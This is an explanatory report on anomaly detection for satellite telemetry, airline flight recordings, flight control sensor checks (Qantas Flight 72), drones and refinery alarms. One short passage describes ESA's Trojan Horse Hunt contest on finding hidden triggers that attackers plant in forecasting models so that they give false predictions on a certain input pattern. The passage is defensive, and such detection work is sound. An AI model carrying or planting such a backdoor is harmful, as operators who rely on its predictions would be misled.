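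The full set has nine test anomalies among 352 rare nominal events. The pruned Telemanom had a recall of 1.000 for anomalies alone, but it raised about 6,000 alarms in all, so fewer than two in a thousand pointed to a real anomaly. The recall figures need some caution because on the full set they are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that the calculation counted six anomalies instead of nine.

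To solve this problem, a detector would need the command record, or a memory of past events that operators had called harmless, rather than greater sensitivity. The benchmark includes 821 kinds of command and 3.5 million executions, but Telemanom and DC-VAE received only the 15 kinds that the team judged most useful, and the isolation forest received none. Even the full command record would not account for every expected event, since some, such as eclipses, happen without a command.

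### The challenge and the hierarchical ensemble

The benchmark team also launched a public challenge on the data-science platform Kaggle, with a hidden test set. Contestants could see their score on 35% of the test set while the challenge ran, and the other 65% determined the final ranking. The challenge used data from Mission 1 and again counted rare nominal events as events to detect.

*A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry that came first on the visible part, with an F0.5 of 0.931, and third on the hidden part, with 0.853. Unlike the methods in the original benchmark, the entry is trained on labelled anomalies.

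The detector cuts each channel into short windows, 50 readings long in the main version. For each window it calculates statistics such as the mean, variance and slope. It also measures how closely the window resembles shapelets, which are short patterns taken from known anomalies. Several models based on decision trees then estimate the chance of an anomaly, and another model combines their estimates into one probability for the channel.

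The next step combines similar channels into groups:

group score = Σ w_c × p_c^γ

Here p_c is the probability for channel c, w_c is that channel's precision on earlier data, and γ is an exponent that reduces weak signals. With γ = 2, for example, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.3 becomes 0.09. A channel that often raises false alarms gets a low weight, so it can't easily trigger an alarm for the whole satellite. A final model turns the group scores into alarms.

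This design directly addresses the growth of false alarms. Its score of 0.853 is far above the 0.061 that the pruned Telemanom reached on all channels of the same mission. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the test data differ, but a gap this large is good evidence that labels and careful combination of channels help. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, generally did better than an LSTM as the final model.

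The results also show the risk of choosing a detector by its visible score. Allegrini and Pompei tried several window lengths, and a combination of three scored 0.929 on the visible part but 0.853 on the hidden part. A combination of two had looked worse beforehand but would have scored 0.900 on the hidden part.

ESA also held a contest, the Trojan Horse Hunt, to find ways of uncovering hidden triggers in forecasting models before operators rely on them. An attacker can plant such a trigger by tampering with a model so that it works normally until a certain pattern appears in its input, and then makes false predictions.

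### Monthly retraining with adaptive thresholds

A new satellite does not yet have years of labelled telemetry for training a detector. Kotowski and colleagues therefore trained their detectors on shorter periods to see how soon they became useful. On the six channels of Mission 1, the pruned Telemanom scored 0.31 with ten months of training data and 0.78 with 21, and improved very little with more. On Mission 2, the isolation forest scored 0.02 with one month and 0.90 with five.

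Alcarria and colleagues avoid the wait by training on one month and testing on the next, throughout the mission. They use a small LSTM autoencoder for Mission 1, where the signals are steady. For Mission 2, where the satellite switches between distinct states, they group similar readings into clusters and flag readings that are far from any cluster or in a sparse region.

Fixed thresholds work badly in such a scheme because the anomaly scores shift from month to month. The detector therefore looks at the highest 2% of the scores in each calibration period and fits a curve to how far they exceed the 98th percentile, u. The threshold is

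T = u + (σ/ξ) × [(p/α)^ξ − 1]

where σ and ξ describe the size and shape of the tail, p is the share of scores above u, and α is the share that should exceed the new threshold. With p = 0.02, α = 0.01 and ξ close to zero, T is about u + 0.69σ. The detector then limits the change to 5% a month, so that one strange month can't move the threshold far. It merges flags less than six hours apart into one alarm.

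The detector's F0.5 was 0.70 on both missions, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.41 on Mission 1, and a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.62 on Mission 2. On Mission 2 it also flagged about 20% of all normal readings. Alarms that cover so much of the record will overlap some events by chance, and the benchmark's correction for this lowers precision by only a fifth.

The evaluation favours the method in two other ways. The score for Mission 1 includes an early period with many events, mostly of one class, when the running F0.5 was above 0.9. Alcarria and colleagues also chose the two models after studying each mission's complete record, which wouldn't be available in a satellite's second month. They propose starting with a general detector and choosing a model once enough data has arrived, but didn't test this.

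Even so, the detector is one of the more realistic attempts so far, because it used no labels and ran on an ordinary processor. Alcarria and colleagues cite an industrial system that also works without labels and scored 0.42 on Mission 1 and 0.88 on Mission 2. Their method is better on one mission and worse on the other.

### The July 2026 comparison

Nguyen and colleagues report that supervised networks did better overall than statistical methods on the same data. Their best result on all channels of Mission 1 is an F0.5 of 0.78, from a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give related channels. This would be a large improvement on the original benchmark's results, but the reported numbers are inconsistent with each other.

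They define accuracy as

correct alarms / (correct alarms + false alarms + missed events)

which follows directly from precision and recall. On the six channels of Mission 1, the graph attention network had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.0115. Its accuracy should then be about 0.011, since it missed nearly everything, but Nguyen and colleagues report 0.898. Such a high value is what one would expect from counting every normal reading as a success. For the statistical methods, the reported accuracies on those channels are close to what the formula gives.

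The supervised networks may therefore have been scored by individual readings and the statistical methods by events, in which case the comparison between them means little. One network's five scores on all channels of Mission 1 are identical to its scores on the 11 channels of Mission 2, which is almost certainly a mistake. The text and the table also list different networks as the fastest to train on Mission 1. The challenge provides better evidence that labels help, because every entry was scored on the same hidden test.

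### Detectors for onboard computers

A detector on the satellite could raise an alarm without waiting for the next contact with the ground. It would have to fit on a small computer, and the subsets of six and 11 channels are meant partly for this use. Kotowski and colleagues report that in earlier work Telemanom ran in real time on a limited number of channels aboard OPS-SAT, an ESA satellite for testing new software.

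On a desktop computer with a graphics card, the adapted Telemanom processed the seven-year test record of Mission 1 in about two hours, so speed isn't the main obstacle on the ground. Training took eight and a half hours, compared with less than two minutes for the limit at five standard deviations. A satellite could receive a trained model from the ground, but frequent retraining on board would be practical only for the simplest methods.

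Memory use also varies widely. The clustering detector of Alcarria and colleagues used about half a gigabyte on average for Mission 2, while their autoencoder needed nearly eight gigabytes for Mission 1. Using a small set of channels eases both limits and, for Telemanom, also avoided the many false alarms. On Mission 1, however, a detector restricted to such a set would be unable to detect almost half of the anomalies.

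## Searching airline flight recordings for unsafe flights

Satellite engineers want an alarm in time to deal with a fault. Hours or days after a flight has ended safely, airlines also search its recordings for habits and defects that could cause a later accident, so that they can change training, procedures or maintenance first.

### How airlines review a flight

European regulators call this work flight data monitoring, and American ones call it Flight Operational Quality Assurance. *Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data* (Li, 2013), an MIT doctoral thesis, describes the usual process. Staff collect the recordings by hand every few days or weeks, or the aircraft transmits them within about 15 minutes of landing. Software on the ground then looks for exceedances, which are values that pass a set limit under specified conditions, such as a large increase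 in engine power below 500 feet on approach. Analysts examine each flagged flight, often as a 3D animation, and decide whether the event was unsafe or harmless. They also track how often each kind of event occurs at each airport.

Airlines usually grade exceedances from Level 1 (minor) to Level 3 (severe). In *Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data* (2012), Das, Li and colleagues examined the last six nautical miles of 25,519 landings at a European airport. About 74% had at least one Level 1 exceedance, 14% had a Level 2 and 3% had a Level 3. Analysts can't examine three-quarters of all landings, so they are unlikely to pay much attention to a flight with only minor exceedances.

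### What fixed limits miss

Exceedance rules find only the problems that someone has defined. Matthews, Das and colleagues describe a flight with a problem that such rules can miss in *Discovering Anomalous Aviation Safety Events using Scalable Data Mining Algorithms*. At about 2,000 feet on approach, the pilot switched the autopilot to altitude mode, but it immediately went back to vertical speed mode. The pilot tried again several times with the same result, then disconnected the autopilot and flew by hand. The aircraft had been too far from the selected altitude for the autopilot to accept the command.

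This was a collective anomaly, because each autopilot mode was acceptable on its own, but their order was unusual. Experts who reviewed the flight saw signs of mode confusion, in which a pilot loses track of what the autopilot is doing. It added work at one of the busiest moments of the flight.

Mechanical defects can also show up in several parameters together. *Multiple Kernel Learning for Heterogeneous Anomaly Detection* (Das, Matthews and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a worn screw mechanism in the tail failed. An informal NASA study later found that searching on a combination of recorded parameters could identify similar aircraft with similar mechanical problems.

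### Multiple kernel anomaly detection

Das and colleagues, most of them at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed multiple kernel anomaly detection (MKAD) to search switch settings and continuous readings together. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two things are. Here it gives 1 for two flights that match completely and 0 for two with nothing in common.

For switches, flaps and landing gear, MKAD lists every change of setting in order. The similarity of flights i and j is

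K_d(i, j) = |LCS(i, j)| / √(l_i × l_j)

where l is the number of changes in each flight. LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest list of changes that occur in both flights in the same order, even if other changes come between them.

For continuous readings such as airspeed, MKAD divides the flight into time windows and averages each parameter within each window. It then replaces each average with a letter that stands for a range of values. The same formula measures how well two strings of letters match, and the average over all parameters is K_c. The overall similarity is a weighted sum:

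k(i, j) = η × K_d(i, j) + (1 − η) × K_c(i, j)

Das and colleagues set η to 0.5, so both parts count equally.

In an invented example, the pilots of a typical flight set the flaps to 10°, lower the landing gear, and then set the flaps to 20° and 45°. The pilots of another flight lower the gear first. The two flights share three changes in the same order, so K_d = 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. Their airspeeds in four windows are D C B A and D D D B, where D is the fastest range and A the slowest. The longest common subsequence is D B, so K_c = 2/4 = 0.5 if airspeed is the only continuous parameter. With η = 0.5, the overall similarity is 0.625.

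A one-class support vector machine then scores each new flight z against the training flights x_i:

f(z) = Σ α_i × k(x_i, z) − ρ

The weights α_i add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the similarities. Training sets most of the weights to zero, leaving nonzero weights only for flights at or beyond the edge of the normal group. It also sets the threshold ρ so that no more than a chosen share of the training flights (10% in this study) falls outside the boundary. MKAD flags a flight if f(z) is negative and ranks the most negative first. If the unusual flight in the example had an average similarity of 0.625 and ρ were 0.70, its score would be −0.075, and MKAD would flag it.

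Das and colleagues first tested MKAD on simulated flights with 12 planted faults. Nine were missing, extra or wrongly ordered switch changes, and three were abnormal continuous readings. MKAD found all 12. Orca found only the three continuous faults, and SequenceMiner, which compares only switch sequences, found eight of the nine switch faults. The paper gives no count of false alarms for this test. NASA's page for *Detecting Anomalies in Multivariate Data Sets with Switching Sequences and Continuous Streams* lists the code and the simulated flights for others to use.

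### What experts found in the flagged flights

The next test used about 2,500 flights by a US regional airline, all landing on the same runway within a year. MKAD flagged 227 of them, or about 9%. An expert judged many of these operationally significant, but most were merely rare. For example, about 1% of the flights lowered the landing gear before the flaps, as in the invented example. The expert saw nothing wrong with this, because pilots can use the gear to slow the aircraft.

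Das and colleagues describe four flights that the expert did consider significant. In one, the pilot broke off the landing and went around for a second attempt. Another was unusually fast at 2,500 feet, and its pilot probably lowered the gear early to lose speed. A third met gusts of up to 70 mph, and the fourth dropped below the normal approach path before recovering. Orca detected none of the four, and SequenceMiner detected only the first two. MKAD also flagged groups of flights by the same aircraft with bad sensor data. Finding these is useful to maintenance staff even if the pilots did nothing unusual.

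A flight can rank high without being dangerous. The mode confusion flight ranked 13th of 19,243 landings, and Matthews and colleagues found that the flights above it had mostly used rare autopilot modes. Another flight ranked 11th of 439 departures. Soon after take-off, the pilot held the nose too high for too long, so the aircraft slowed to within 12 knots of its estimated stall speed, below which the wings no longer produce enough lift. Some of the flights ranked above it had just taken off in an uncommon direction or in strong wind.

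Once experts recognise a hazard, they can search for other examples of it. A search for flights with switch sequences like those in the mode confusion case found one nearly identical flight and 12 with some of the same behaviour. An airline can use these results to tell whether it has a single odd flight or a training problem.

### Cluster-based detection and exceedance checks

Flights can be normal in several ways. *Anomaly detection in onboard-recorded flight data* (Li, Gariel and colleagues, 2011) reports three groups of normal take-offs by Boeing 777s: a large main group, take-offs from one high-altitude airport, and take-offs at reduced power. The paper's method, ClusterAD, lines up the recordings at a fixed moment, such as touchdown, and turns each flight into one long list of numbers. It groups flights with similar lists into clusters and flags flights that belong to no cluster. Analysts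 do not need to know the number of clusters in advance.

Das, Li and colleagues ran MKAD and ClusterAD on the 25,519 European landings and compared the results with the airline's exceedance checks. Li later added a version of ClusterAD that groups individual moments instead of whole flights. The table shows how many of the 729 landings with Level 3 exceedances each method found when it flagged roughly the most unusual 10% of flights. The last column is calculated from the number of flights flagged.

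| Method | Level 3 landings found | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| MKAD | 86 (12%) | 71 |
| ClusterAD, whole flights | 220 (30%) | 73 |
| ClusterAD, individual moments | about 510 (70%) | 73 |

MKAD therefore did little better than chance at finding severe exceedances. Many of the flights it flagged ended in visual landings, in which the pilot steers by sight instead of following the airport's instrument landing system. MKAD flagged 47% of the flights with visual landings and only 4% of those that used the instrument system, probably because the two kinds of landing involve different autopilot settings. Comparing visual landings only with each other might remove many of these alarms.

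These methods are mainly meant to find unsafe flights that the exceedance checks miss or underrate. Both MKAD and ClusterAD flagged a landing that approached fast and unsteadily, with high engine power followed by a sharp reduction. The exceedance checks recorded only Level 1 events for this landing. Experts thought the pilot should ideally have gone around, and that such an approach could end in an overrun on a shorter runway.

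Only MKAD found that a flight had landed automatically in thick fog with one autopilot engaged. Procedures require two, so that the landing can continue if one fails. Only two of the 568 automatic landings in the data were flown this way. The exceedance checks also flagged this flight, but for low speed at touchdown and a questionable flap setting.

Both methods missed a landing where the nose rose so quickly that the tail might have struck the runway. Their input didn't include the rate of nose movement, for which the airline had written a rule. They also missed a landing with two brief speed deviations, because its readings were normal for most of the approach.

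In *Analysis of flight data using clustering techniques for detecting abnormal operations* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2015), both methods found hazards that the exceedance rules missed or underrated, but they missed most of the severe exceedances. Li, Das and colleagues conclude that both methods surpass exceedance detection, but an airline that replaced its rules with either one would lose more than it gained. It makes more sense to use the methods alongside the rules.

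Experts also disagree about which flights are dangerous. Li asked four airline pilots to review 16 flights that one or both versions of ClusterAD had flagged. All four considered one flight hazardous, but the pilots were evenly divided on another. They agreed most often about flights that both versions had flagged. However, the pilots saw the data in different formats, which may have caused some of the disagreement.

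### NASA's public recordings

Airlines rarely share their recordings. In 2012, NASA published data from about 170,000 US flights by 35 aircraft, with 186 parameters and no names of airlines or crews. *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2025), from the University of Malta and the company QuAero, used 674 landings at Detroit by one of these aircraft. Experts reviewed flagged landings and identified 25 real anomalies, mostly unstable approaches and late preparation for landing.

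| Method | Correct detections | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for a stable approach | 22 | 0 | 3 |
| K-means clustering | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| DBSCAN clustering | 21 | 34 | 4 |
| Local outlier factor, standard threshold | 25 | 90 | 0 |
| Local outlier factor, adjusted threshold | 25 | 1 | 0 |

The local outlier factor, a density method that Ozbek and colleagues also tested on SWaT, had perfect recall partly because of the test design. The researchers looked for real anomalies only among the 115 flights that this method flagged at its standard threshold, so it couldn't miss any at that setting. The experts reviewed only 46 of these flights, and the researchers assumed that the rest, which had lower scores, were normal. The fixed rules did well, finding 22 flights, and the best learned method added three more.

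A second NASA dataset covers final approaches as the aircraft pass 1,000 feet. Experts labelled three kinds of anomaly: late use of the flaps, deviations from the approach path, and abnormal speed. In *Improving Variational Autoencoder Using Random Fourier Transformation*, Akbari Asanjan, Memarzadeh and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on ten parameters from normal approaches and used the reconstruction error to find the anomalies.

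Neural networks tend to learn slow changes first and may never learn fast ones well. The study therefore added a step that turns each set of readings x into waves of different frequencies:

γ(x) = [cos(2πb_1·x), sin(2πb_1·x), …, cos(2πb_m·x), sin(2πb_m·x)]

The frequencies b are random in one version, and the network learns them in another. The table compares a plain autoencoder with the best of the six networks for each anomaly. The figures are averages over ten runs.

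| Anomaly | Plain autoencoder: precision | Recall | Best network: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late flaps | 50% | 54% | 63% | 84% | 0.72 |
| Path | 39% | 11% | 59% | 31% | 0.40 |
| Speed | 50% | 5% | 54% | 9% | 0.15 |

The extra step helped with every kind of anomaly, and random frequencies worked about as well as learned ones. But even the best network missed about 11 of every 12 speed anomalies. Airlines' existing exceedance rules for approach speed would probably be a better way to find many of these flights.

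### General aviation and maintenance records

Small aircraft have fewer sensors than airliners, and their owners rarely employ flight data analysts. In *A Heterogeneous Long-Micro Scale Cascading Architecture for General Aviation Health Management*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for mechanical faults in 28,935 flights by a training fleet of Cessna 172s. The data comes from the National General Aviation Flight Information Database (NGAFID) and has 23 channels, including engine temperatures, fuel flow and battery voltage.

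The labels for these flights come from records of unscheduled maintenance, with flights before a repair labelled as faulty and flights after it as healthy. This takes much less work than having experts review each flight, but the labels are often wrong. A mechanic may have replaced a part as a precaution, or a repaired aircraft may have another defect that nobody has found.

The best detector classified 77% of flights correctly. The test had similar numbers of healthy and faulty flights, but a flight school would see a much smaller share of faulty ones. If one flight in a hundred had a fault, and the detector misclassified healthy and faulty flights at the same rate, it would raise about 30 false alarms for each correct one. Chen and colleagues also found that the faulty flights the detector missed looked almost exactly like healthy ones. Some of them may have been healthy, so a better network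 might not improve accuracy much.

Their full system first decides whether a flight is faulty and then tries to identify which of 36 kinds of maintenance problem it has. They judged it with a score that gives more weight to missed faults:

score = correct results / (correct results + 2.5 × missed faults + 1.0 × false alarms)

The system scored 0.61 and a competing network scored 0.57, although the competing network had slightly higher ordinary accuracy (64% versus 63%). The factor of 2.5 reflects a judgement about safety, and an operator with few mechanics might choose a lower factor.

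### A list for analysts

A search run after landing can use the whole flight, whereas a live detector has only the readings so far. The search can also align the flight with thousands of others at touchdown and take hours to run, and it doesn't have to interrupt anyone. The airline decides how many flights its analysts can review and selects that many of the flights ranked most anomalous.

False alarms still take up analysts' time. Das and colleagues say a moderate-sized fleet typically makes 1,000 flights a day. If an analyst needs half an hour per flight, reviewing the most unusual 1% of a day's flights takes five hours, and reviewing 10% takes 50 hours. Matthews and colleagues reduce the work by grouping similar flagged flights and showing experts only a few from each group.

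If a detector misses a hazard on one flight, the airline may still discover it on a later flight if it recurs. A method that detects a hazard on 30% of the flights where it occurs has a 97% chance of detecting it at least once in ten such flights, if each detection is independent. More flights don't help if the detector never receives the relevant parameter, as with the possible tail strike.

Anomaly detection can also miss hazards that are common. Das, Li and colleagues give the example of pilots who hold the nose up too long after the main wheels touch down, which risks slamming the nose wheel onto the runway. The practice is unacceptable but fairly common, so a method that looks for unusual flights may treat it as normal. An exceedance rule written for this practice would still flag it.

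## Qantas Flight 72 and faulty sensor data in flight controls

An airliner's flight control computers also check sensor data for faults, but they must do so in flight and within about a second. On 7 October 2008 such a check failed on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, and the aircraft pitched down twice without a command from the pilots. The check was a fixed rule that engineers wrote in the early 1990s, not a learned model. The fullest account is *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

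### Two dives over the Indian Ocean

On an A330, the pilots' controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. To do this safely, the computers need the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the computers can lower the nose to prevent that. Three air data units supply the angle independently, each from its own sensor on the fuselage.

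At 12:40:26 local time, in smooth air at 37,000 feet, unit 1 began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. At 12:40:34 the angle of attack reported by the unit jumped from 2.1° to 50.6° and back. At 12:42:27 the nose dropped, reaching 8.4° below level. The captain pulled back on the sidestick almost at once, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds, and it lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. In a second, milder dive at 12:45:08, it lost another 400 feet.

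The first dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. More than 60 passengers had been seated with their belts unfastened. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed at 13:32.

Unit 1's processor had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another, so the flight control computers received some other quantity labelled as angle of attack. The unit's self-test detected errors in its position and motion data and marked them invalid, but the unit sent out the false air data as valid. Investigators never found what triggered the fault.

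### A check with a gap at 1.2 seconds

For most measurements, the A330's computers used the median of the three units' values, so a single wrong value had little effect. They treated the angle of attack differently because sensor 1 was on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong in the same way and outvote a correct sensor 1. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and kept sensor 3 for checking:

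1. They compared each value with the median of the three, 25 times a second.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 was too far from the median, they ignored the current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a sensor stayed too far from the median for more than one second, they rejected its unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average without checking it against the median. They then went back to normal operation, in which the value could change only gradually.

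The unchecked value in the last step could be wrong if a second spike began during the hold and was still present when it ended. The step had seemed safe because the computers would reject a unit with a lasting fault 0.2 seconds before the hold ended, and a single short spike would be over by then.

Both flight recorders stored the angle of attack only once a second, too rarely to capture the exact sequence. Airbus reconstructed the first dive by simulation, which gives this timeline:

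| Seconds after the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 | jumps to 50.6° | 2.3° (held) |
| Less than 1.0 | returns to 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Before 1.2 | jumps to 50.6° again | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 | still 50.6° | 26° (accepted unchecked) |
| About 1.6 | returns to 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |
| About 3.0 | 2.3° | low enough to end the nose-down command |

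The 26° is the average of 50.6° from sensor 1 and 2.3° from sensor 2. The limit on how fast the value could change, which normally protects against spikes, then prolonged the error. The second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the hold, but the false value took much longer to fall, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' inputs had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

Two protective functions responded to the false angle and together moved the elevators 10° nose-down, close to the maximum they could command. A larger spike would have done less harm, because the computers would have switched to a backup mode without one of the two functions if the angle they used had exceeded 30°. With sensor 2 at 2.3°, a spike of 58° would have been enough to trigger the switch.

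The aircraft had three primary flight control computers, but they all ran the same rule. Computer 1 commanded the first dive and was then no longer in charge because its two internal channels disagreed. Computer 2 was in charge when the second dive began. Triggering that dive took a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes. Each recorder logged more than 40 spikes during the flight, so the rule filtered out nearly all of them.

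### How the flaw passed review and testing

Airbus originally planned to reuse the smaller A320's rule, which had no 1.2-second hold. During a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus introduced the flaw when it redesigned the rule to prevent this.

The new rule went through a safety assessment, simulations and tests. The assessment listed the danger of a nose-down command that pilots couldn't counteract, but it included only one way for false data to cause this, with two units failing at the same time. Airbus put the chance of that below one in a billion per flight hour. It knew that single spikes occurred, but neither its own experience nor the unit manufacturer's failure analysis suggested that one unit might send dozens, so nobody had a reason to test two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

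The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically testing all kinds of input in each of the rule's modes, and especially when it switched between modes. Such testing is a lot of work for a whole flight control system, but more reasonable for a small change to a critical part.

The Flight 72 accident was the only known one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, which share the design. The underlying fault in the air data unit occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation. European guidance classed a failure as "hazardous" if it might seriously injure or kill a small proportion of those on board, and allowed such a failure up to once in ten million flight hours. The observed rate was within that limit, but one accident is weak evidence of the true rate. If the true rate were 1.7 times the permitted maximum, there would still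 be a 5% chance of at most one accident in 28 million hours.

The same unit on the same aircraft had already failed in the same way in September 2006, without affecting the flight path. Maintenance staff realigned and tested it, found nothing wrong, and left it in service.

### The warnings in the cockpit

In the two minutes before the first dive, the crew heard at least 22 caution chimes, ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings, about one every three seconds. The stall and overspeed warnings were false and contradicted each other, since a stall warning normally means the aircraft is flying too slowly. The warnings continued until landing, and the crew couldn't silence them.

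The crew could have prevented the dives only by switching off the air data part of unit 1, but they had no indication that they should. The display reported a fault in the unit's other half, which measures position and motion, and none of its many messages indicated a problem that could affect the flight controls. A fault message for the air data was not recorded until 33 minutes after the failure began.

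Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off both halves of a unit if the position and motion half reported a fault. This instruction helped when another Qantas A330 had the same failure in December 2008. Its crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. On Flight 72, the first dive came almost two minutes after the computers detected the fault in the position and motion half.

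Airbus then removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that rejects a unit whose angle of attack keeps jumping. The new software also suppresses false stall warnings from a rejected unit. Qantas had installed it on all its A330s by November 2009. The unit's manufacturer tried adding a direct check for mislabelled data, but this slowed other tasks, so it made an existing self-test stricter instead. Airbus also added the lessons about false input patterns to its guidance for designers, according to the ATSB's summary of that safety issue, *AO 2008 070 SI 04* (2011).

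### The Boeing 737 MAX and the 2025 A320 recall

The Boeing 737 MAX had a more basic weakness, because MCAS, a function that could push the nose down, used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any given flight. False readings from that sensor activated MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing changed the software to compare the two sensors and disable MCAS if they disagree. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, but that doesn't matter much for MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it. The A330 has three sensors because it needs a usable angle of attack throughout the flight.

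In October 2025, a JetBlue A320 suddenly lost altitude on the way from Cancún to Newark, injuring several people. A month later, Airbus said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and recalled about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. Most needed only a return to an earlier software version. The radiation explanation came from Airbus at the time of the recall, not from accident investigators.

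The ATSB had considered whether a high-energy particle striking a chip had similarly caused the fault in Flight 72's air data unit, but didn't have enough evidence to confirm or rule it out. If radiation corrupts data inside a flight control computer, comparing the sensors won't reveal it, because they may all be right. To catch the error, the aircraft needs to check what the computer does with their readings.

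### What a learned detector could add

A learned detector could either decide which readings the flight control computers use, or identify a failing unit and warn the crew. The first job leaves very little time, because the A330's computers compared readings every 40 milliseconds and had to reach a decision before the hold ended.

The second job would have been much easier on Flight 72, because the first recorded spike came 113 seconds before the first dive. A detector that monitored all of unit 1's measurements would have found many of them jumping at once. But simple rules could have done this too. One could have counted the spikes, as Airbus's new software in effect does, and another could have flagged the air data as suspect as soon as the unit reported a fault in its other half. A learned detector would be most useful for failures that no engineer has anticipated, and no engineer had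 anticipated this one before Flight 72.

False alarms would be a serious problem if the detector could act on its own. At 25 checks a second, it makes 90,000 decisions per flight hour. If a wrong decision could cause a dive like Flight 72's, the limit of one per ten million flight hours would allow about one such error in 900 billion decisions. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30 million flight hours without an error, slightly more than all A330s and A340s had flown by the end of 2009.

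### Runtime detectors for drones

Researchers have tried learned detectors in flight mostly on drones, where a mistake does less harm. In *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*, Tan, Minn and colleagues (2025) combined 44 rules, most of them mined from flight logs, with five unsupervised models. The system, RADD, raises an alarm if the data break a rule or most of the models classify a reading as abnormal.

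On simulated flights, RADD flagged an average of 93.8% of faulty readings across six kinds of fault, and 2.3% of normal ones. At the A330's 25 checks a second, that rate would produce a false flag about every two seconds. Tan and colleagues point out that most false flags were isolated, so an operator could require several in a row, but the delay may be too long for a flight control computer.

On five of the six faults, the rules detected just as much alone as with the models. When a barometer status was stuck at zero, the rules caught every faulty reading, while the models caught only 2.5%. Adding the models raised detection from 28% to 68% for a motor fault that left the drone at 70% of its normal capacity. The drone could still fly with this fault, and few of its readings broke a rule.

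RADD took about 1.3 seconds to analyse each reading on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that can also control a drone. That is longer than the A330's hold. One of the five models took nearly all of this time because it had to be refitted for every new reading, while checking the rules took almost none. Without that model, the analysis would take roughly 50 milliseconds, but the result of the vote might change.

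The rules also made the alarms easier to understand. Of 20 computer science students, 18 correctly identified a drone's fault when shown the broken rules, compared with three when shown only the raw data. Flight 72's crew lacked this kind of explanation, although the students, unlike the crew, weren't flying at the time.

### What European certification would require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in a 2024 concept paper, and in November 2025 it proposed turning this guidance into formal specifications. The 2024 paper covers systems that assist people or work with them; EASA left more autonomous systems for later. A detector that advised the crew to switch off unit 1 would fit this scope, but it would be much harder to fit one that rejected sensors by itself, too fast for a pilot to intervene.

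Under the 2024 guidance, the developer would have to define the conditions in which the detector is meant to work and show that the training and test data represent them. The developer would also have to measure how well the model handles new data and small disturbances, and monitor in service whether the inputs stay within the defined conditions. The crew would need explanations they can understand and use in the time available. The model couldn't continue learning in flight.

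A failure like unit 1's is difficult to cover this way. Nobody had recorded one when Airbus designed the A330, so the training data couldn't have included it. A detector trained only on normal flights wouldn't need an example, but its developer would still have to show that it responds safely to many kinds of false data, including patterns nobody has seen. Engineers failed to foresee one such pattern for a rule with only a few steps, and a neural network is much harder to examine.

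EASA also expected to limit machine learning in software that must meet the two strictest assurance levels, which apply where an error could have catastrophic or hazardous effects. Software that selects angle-of-attack data for an A330's flight controls belongs in that group. For now, a learned detector is more likely to be approved if it advises the crew while the computers still use fixed rules to choose sensors.

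## The Milford Haven explosion, alarm overload and the rules for AI in control rooms

A detector that only advises people is useful only if they have time to read its alarms. Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, did not have time to read theirs before an explosion on 24 July 1994, because there were far too many. These were conventional alarms, as the accident predates learned detectors in control rooms.

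### Five hours from the storm to the explosion

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation report in 1997. Shortly before 8 am, an electrical storm reached the refinery. Lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil and disturbed the other units. During the morning, staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

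One of the cracker's columns, the debutaniser, separates butane and lighter gases from petrol. Its outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, so the column filled and its relief valves sent the excess to the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. The flare system could not handle that much liquid. A corroded pipe at the flare drum's outlet broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded at 13:23. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

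In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The crew of Qantas Flight 72 received warnings at a similar rate, but for only two minutes before the first dive. Too many of the refinery's alarms had a high priority, so the operators couldn't use priority to decide which to read first.

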